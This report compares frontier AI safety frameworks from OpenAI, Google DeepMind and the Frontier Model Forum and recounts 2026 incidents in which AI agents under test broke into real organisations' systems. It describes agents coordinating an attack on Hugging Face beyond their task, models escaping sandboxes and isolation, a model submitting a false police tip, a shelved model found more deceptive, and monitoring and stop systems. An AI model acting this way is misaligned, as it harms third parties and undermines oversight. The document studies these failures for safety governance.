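Before version 2, OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels, so OpenAI may now release a model rated High if the safeguards are good enough. Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

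Fortune summarised the clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model once a rival had released a similar one. That summary omits the conditions, but they leave OpenAI considerable discretion. If a rival's unprotected model is already available, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk, and it can easily be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. The clause does not require board approval, whereas Anthropic's policy does when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

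In September 2026 OpenAI said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Such approaches could make the clause less important, because fewer rivals would release dangerous models without safeguards.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the designation definite on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Broadly, this level means that a model with suitable tools can break into many well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, without a person guiding each step.

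Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. During this test it also found and used two zero-days.

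OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is strong evidence of the ability, but it does not quite show that the threshold was met as written, because the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI gave detailed results for only a few and judged that the ability would carry over to others. The framework allows such judgements, and a developer that treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability has good reason to err on the side of assuming that the ability carries over.

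At the High level, many safeguards can wait until release because most malicious users cannot access a model before then, though protection against theft of the weights is needed earlier. A misaligned Critical model could attack other systems without a malicious user while OpenAI is still training or testing it, and OpenAI's own computers are among the nearest targets. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could also undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

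OpenAI therefore built safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised action by the model. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and the investigators behind them have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, about 1 in 12.

OpenAI developed the test for unauthorised action after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. These are large improvements, at least under test conditions.

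OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but not for giving everyone the full cyber abilities. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may flag other customers' legitimate work as an attack, even when it has nothing to do with security. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, stops.

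### A halt that became a series of pauses

If a model is Critical, Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused different parts of its work for different lengths of time.

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let work resume one kind at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause covered only some aspects of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). From 7 August, OpenAI suspended only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It held back some larger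 training runs for future versions of Astra until the new requirements were in place, and restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

One defence of this sequence is that the rule applies only once a model reaches the Critical level, and by then OpenAI had set stricter requirements, though in blog posts rather than in the framework. The framework describes safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models became Critical. Outsiders therefore had no general Critical standard to judge Astra's safeguards by. OpenAI's model reached the Critical level while the old framework was still in force, whereas Anthropic had rewritten its rules before its models reached the levels it doubted it could handle.

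In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted this as an admission that the framework was out of date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause.

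### Watching models in training and stopping them

The July break-in showed that a check before release can do little about risks that arise during research. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which this internal test lacked, would have prevented the incident.

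Before August, OpenAI monitored its largest training runs and staff use of its strongest models, but not all training that involved tools. That month, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the rule to every use with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

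The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A month later, OpenAI responded more slowly than that. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

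On 9 November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models in research. *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself fails. Because it works on the computers that run the models, it does not depend on researchers building a stop button into each experiment.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they don't include the time people spend working out whether an alarm is real. OpenAI has removed that step for the most clear-cut case. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, they stop the work automatically.

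### Safety cases and a shelved model

During the September pause, OpenAI also began to expect more evidence before training continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but it doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The company is working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

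The same day, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

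OpenAI had limited the first Astra because of its capabilities, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Version 2 has no threshold for behaviour. Good alignment is only one of the arguments a Safeguards Report can include, and the framework does not specify how much deception is acceptable. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a release over misalignment, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much misalignment would lead OpenAI to do so again. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

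### Reviews at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

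During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the weak points. Research models have often not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Researchers also run them on a larger scale than the public does. 日本時事新聞 cites a project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

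Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of real programming tasks to see how it behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan in its reasoning. Internal use has the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons as public use.

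Before public release, OpenAI tests the model further and reviews the alerts raised during staff use. Outsiders run some of the tests on the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators compare activity across many accounts to find misuse that filters miss in a single conversation. If any safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if no one was harmed, and discloses the case where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

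These reviews address the main weakness of a check at release, but the published account describes what OpenAI examines more fully than it describes the results that would make a model fail.

### The rewrite and the version for regulators

The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was not among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 17 November, still used the three tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. Version 2 therefore seems to have still been in use then, with the new rules for training added alongside it.

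OpenAI had already published a companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It restates OpenAI's practices in terms of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

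The Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework overlap, but only the first relies on legal thresholds for training compute. A model trained with little compute could therefore be dangerous enough to fall under the Preparedness Framework yet remain below a legal threshold. The documents may also define catastrophic risk differently, so a finding under one does not automatically hold under the other.

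### Terms for outside assessors

Version 2 commits OpenAI to little independent checking. OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may seek expert opinions but does not have to.

In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

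The terms resemble those that Anthropic gave METR in October. The assessment's value will depend largely on the agreed scope. An assessor with access to the monitoring system's alerts could check whether staff now stop a suspicious model within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows.

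## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Frontier Model Forum's shared terms

Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By then all six had published safety frameworks, each with its own vocabulary, and the Forum had begun to issue non-binding reports that compare them and propose common terms. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets an early warning below each dangerous level of ability. It also covers manipulation and models that could undermine human control, two dangers that do not fit easily into the Forum's scheme.

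### What counts as a frontier risk

Companies have ordinary procedures for most of the harms their products can cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that call for something more:

- *heightened marginal risk*: the model makes the harm easier than existing tools, such as search engines, already do;
- *severity and scale*: many people could suffer severe harm, or the losses could reach tens of billions of dollars;
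- *credibility*: there is a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely;
- *velocity and irreversibility*: the harm could come too fast for anyone to respond, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI's five criteria are nearly the same, but OpenAI also requires that a risk be measurable. This keeps its framework testable, but it excludes dangers for which nobody has yet built a good test. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is also about ten times higher.

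To find such risks, analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what a model could contribute to it. They can also start with something a model can do and ask who could misuse it. The Forum found its members converging on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the AI itself. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. The credibility of risks from autonomous behaviour is the hardest to judge, because these risks have no historical precedent.

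### Four kinds of threshold

A developer that has identified a risk needs a rule for when to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of rule.

| Threshold | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | The computing power that went into training. | Better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, while many large models are harmless. |
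| **Capability** | Whether the model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. | It ignores how people will use the system after release. |
| **Outcome** | Whether the model would make a specified disaster scenario achievable. | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write and to test. |
| **Risk** | The estimated probability and size of the harm. | Nobody can yet estimate these reliably for AI. |

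Risk thresholds come closest to what society cares about, and they work in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is possible because regulators have decades of accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable accident data or understanding of how their systems fail. The expected harm from biological misuse, for instance, depends on how many people try to make a weapon, how often they succeed and how many people each success kills. A tenfold uncertainty in the number of attempts therefore produces a tenfold uncertainty in the expected harm.

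A capability test mostly indicates how often attackers would succeed, so it is only an indirect measure of risk. But a developer can run one before release without knowing how many attackers exist, and the result tracks risk more closely than a count of computing operations does. The Forum says this compromise is why capability thresholds became the most common kind. It considers such counts useful mainly as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

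A capability threshold doesn't account for context. The building-supplies wholesaler's payment agent, for example, created a new danger even though it ran on the same model as the company's chatbot. Most frameworks therefore add a second step. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer assesses whether it is safe enough to release or train further with its safeguards in place. Meta used outcome thresholds for this step, rating the risk of a model in its planned form of release as moderate, high or critical. The same model could get a higher risk rating if Meta intended to publish its weights.

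Developers must also choose a baseline for measuring how much danger a model adds. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, gives a stable standard but may hold back a careful company while careless ones go ahead. A baseline that moves with the market can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if ten models in turn each raise the chance of an attack by 5% over its previous level, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise the chance by 63%.

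### From a fear of bioweapons to a testable threshold

The fear that AI will help an amateur make a biological weapon is too vague to test. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) shows how Forum members had narrowed it to slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses that threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

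The threshold concerns novices, so a study should recruit novices rather than biologists. It covers help at any stage, so a test of textbook knowledge covers only part of it. The comparison also requires a second group that works without the model.

The Forum then lists tasks that would be warning signs if a model did them much better than other resources:

- coming up with or judging ideas for a biological threat at an expert's level;
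- helping someone acquire materials and equipment;
- helping with design and formulation, for example by troubleshooting a laboratory protocol;
- helping with release;
- carrying out biological research on its own.

Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks are suited to testing whether a model can do research autonomously. Experts can probe the model to judge its ideas, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model, can show whether it helps novices troubleshoot. A high score doesn't mean that a novice could build a weapon, because the novice would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore treats reaching the threshold as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

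Forum members measured uplift against different baselines, which could change a result. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. A new model that helped novices no more than an existing free one would show almost no uplift by Amazon's measure but might show a great deal by OpenAI's.

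### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind (2024) derived its thresholds by tracing the paths through which a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum ability each path required. It calls these minimums Critical Capability Levels. The current levels are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

| Critical Capability Level | Ability | Recommended security |
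|---|---|---|
| **CBRN uplift** | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | 2+ |
| **Cyber uplift** | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. | 2+ |
| **Harmful manipulation** (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so systematically and substantially that severe harm could reasonably follow. | 2+ |
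| **Research acceleration** | Has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. | 3 |
| **Research automation** | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. | 4 |

The security numbers refer to RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and simulated attacks. The company does not ask for tighter security at the CBRN level because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. States might well want to steal a model that has reached the cyber level, but Google DeepMind expects automated defences to limit the damage and judges that tighter security would slow innovation too much.

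For the misuse levels, Google DeepMind compares a model against a world without generative AI, so the model can reach a level even if rivals offer the same help. When Google DeepMind later decides whether to release the model, it can conclude that the release adds little risk if a comparable public model has weaker safeguards. It also says that its measures will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic used a similar argument when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

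Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark less extreme dangers. The first such level for CBRN covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of its remaining risk, while one at a critical level also needs a safety case.

### Alert thresholds and the timing of tests

A test before release measures what the model can do at that time, but later versions may be more capable. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level, meant to trigger early enough that no model reaches the level before the next full assessment.

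The distance between the alert and the critical level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test and models gain up to 15 points between full assessments. The alert must then be set at 65 or lower. A model that scores 64 doesn't trigger it, but the next version should score at most 79 by the next assessment. If models improve twice as fast, Google DeepMind has to lower the alert to 50 or test twice as often. The framework provides for both responses but gives no figures for the alerts.

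Google DeepMind does a full assessment of each new frontier model before its first external release. Testers give the model tools, extra computing power and supporting software to approximate what outsiders might build with it. After each later round of post-training, the refinement that follows main training, staff check whether the model's abilities have grown. They repeat the full assessment only if the growth could undermine the original reason for accepting the risk. Like OpenAI's rule, this one can miss an update that worsens a model's behaviour without increasing its abilities. Google DeepMind may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

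When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead raise the alert threshold. Raising it is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it also lets the company make its own alerts less sensitive.

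The rules at the critical level depend on the danger. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use only for external releases. For the research levels, it also requires them for high-risk use inside the company. Further training depends only on whether the weights are secure enough, so the framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model. Reaching the cyber level would not by itself require safeguards on an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the rules for misaligned models might require them.

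The framework is also vague about who decides, assigning approval to "the appropriate governance function", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI name the people responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the tracked levels and the tighter security standard but criticises the thin section on governance and the limited accountability to outsiders.

### Manipulation as a tracked risk

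Google DeepMind (2025) added the manipulation level in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing its models for persuasion before release. The two companies disagreed about which risks belong in such a framework. OpenAI required the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society has defences against it, but treats this as a reason for moderate security rather than for leaving the risk out. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because harm that starts slowly can still be hard to reverse.

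Manipulation is harder to test for than cyberattacks, where a break-in either works or fails. A model may use much the same skill to talk a smoker into quitting as to talk a patient out of treatment. Changing someone's mind in an experiment is also very different from causing harm on a severe scale. For this reason, Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory and expects to revise it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes more pages to comparing the model with this level than with the CBRN and cyber levels combined.

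### Models that might undermine human control

Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, already covered both misuse and deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Deceptive alignment means a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set no level for undermining safeguards.

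Google DeepMind now has a tracked level for the combination of situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The combination matters because a model with only stealth might not know which monitor to avoid, while one with only awareness would probably be caught. A model reaches the level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, so the company has to assume that the level has been reached when the evidence is unclear.

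The developer must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff using the model for high-stakes work. If the risk is too high, the developer can either add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, or accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. The second option is weaker because much of the evidence for it comes from tests, which a model with good situational awareness may detect.

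### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google published its safety results. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) found that the model still had no model card, the short document that summarises a model's tests and limits. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

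ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same alert threshold in February 2026, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, and that neither reached the critical level. The alert is supposed to warn that a model may be close to the critical level, yet successive models stayed between the two for most of a year. Google DeepMind may have left a generous margin, or the wording of the critical level may leave a lot to judgement. The published thresholds are not precise enough to tell which explanation is right.

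By autumn 2026 Google was initially limiting access to its strongest models because of their cyber abilities. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*) and to everyone two weeks later. Google concluded that Argon was automating some parts of AI development but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. A few weeks later, METR estimated a twofold acceleration for Anthropic. The two results are hard to compare because Google DeepMind's level requires a "substantial" acceleration and gives no figure.

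The newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model. It too went first to selected defenders, with wider access to come through a programme called Fairwind. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, organisations must pass a background check, keep logs of their use and let only their own security teams use the model. Google promised access for developers and the public as soon as possible but gave no date.

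Google DeepMind can apply safeguards before a model reaches the critical cyber level, so a staged release does not show that the model has reached it. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon, so defenders were again using a model before its card appeared. In July, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 of the framework as the latest, and Google's October report on Argon used both critical and tracked levels.

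### Why a described ability is not yet a test

The main objection to capability thresholds is that people can agree on the description of an ability and still disagree about whether a model has it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises this objection in discussing Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Two developers could honestly disagree about whether the same study shows "significant" uplift. In a hypothetical study, 6 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 3 of another 20 complete it without the model. One developer could call the uplift significant because the model doubled the success rate. The other could disagree because 14 of the 20 novices who used the model still failed, and a difference of three people might easily be chance.

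The Forum says that nobody has defined "significant" uplift and suggests that the industry try to agree on a definition. Until then, it recommends that developers rely on cumulative evidence by combining several kinds of test, concentrating on the steps that usually stop an attacker, and judging the results together. This helps when the tests miss different things, since a study with novices can reveal practical help that a written benchmark doesn't detect. It helps much less if every test omits the same thing, such as the manual skill that laboratory work requires. The Forum also says it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough, so two companies with identical results could still reach opposite decisions.

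Alert thresholds make the exact capability threshold matter less, because safeguards can start before a model reaches it. But alert thresholds depend on the same tests. Developers could reduce disputes by deciding before a study who counts as a novice, what tools the comparison group may use and how large a difference will trigger safeguards. OpenAI already chooses some of its indicative scores in advance. If the Forum's members published such rules in the same format, outsiders could at least see when two companies were measuring different things.

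## The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026

Developers rely on tests to show whether a model is dangerous before it can do harm. In 2026, AI agents did harm during such tests by breaking into the computers of real organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed such cases. In October, Anthropic also disclosed milder incidents on ordinary websites, including a false tip to the police about a murder. The developers' frameworks had some rules for models used inside the company, but they covered tests mainly as a way to measure how dangerous a model is and did much less to address the harm a test could cause.

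### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it had left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity in order to measure the models' full ability.

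The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Some of these were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that paused for this reason, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

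Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they also reached five customer datasets.

Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

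### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began on 23 July and within a day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. A second search, which began in August, found a fourth. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

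- *Claude Opus 4.7* had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
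- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

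Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), included tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data that required a token or a payment, and getting around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins.

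In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

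Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so a threshold for dangerous abilities would not have flagged this one. To send a false tip, the model needed permission to submit forms on live websites but no unusual skill. Running the test on copies of the pages would have prevented the false tip.

### Where the frameworks applied

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype under test that OpenAI never meant to release. The Preparedness Framework also covered significant internal agents, but the prototype was not clearly one of them. The framework required strong safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI did not identify a Critical model until August. The harm to Hugging Face fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

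The framework's practice of testing models that rarely refuse, and giving them the best available tools, also made the tests riskier. The practice is sensible as long as the test environment contains the model, but a more capable model needs a more secure environment, which has to be in place before anyone knows how capable the model is.

Anthropic's policy covered more activity inside the company, through its misalignment threshold and its Risk Reports on some internal models. Anthropic also monitored the coding agents that its staff used. But the company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Google DeepMind's rules for its critical cyber level left a similar gap.

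The complaint that these rules were built around public release is therefore correct about tests but overstated about internal use. OpenAI, for example, already monitored how its staff used its strongest models, but it did not monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

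Anthropic's own checks support the complaint about tests. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its publicly released model, would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The tests ran without this protection, although it was already in place for customers.

Monitoring after the event was also slow.

| Event | When it happened | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
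| **Attack on Hugging Face** | 10–13 July | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to make the connection the next day. |
| **Three of Anthropic's break-ins** | April at the earliest | A search of old transcripts found them on 24 July. |
| **Anthropic's fourth break-in** | January | A second search, which began in August, covered transcripts that the first had missed. |
| **False police tip** | 18 July | Anthropic discovered it more than two months later. |

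### Accident, misalignment or foreseeable harm

Anthropic at first described the break-ins by its models as more an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told something false about their surroundings and appeared to believe it. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as to the misconfiguration. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

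The new judgement came partly from experiments that restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

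Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but it is less certain that one would have stopped Mythos 5. The research model that had called off its attack kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its behaviour was less reassuring than Anthropic had thought in July.

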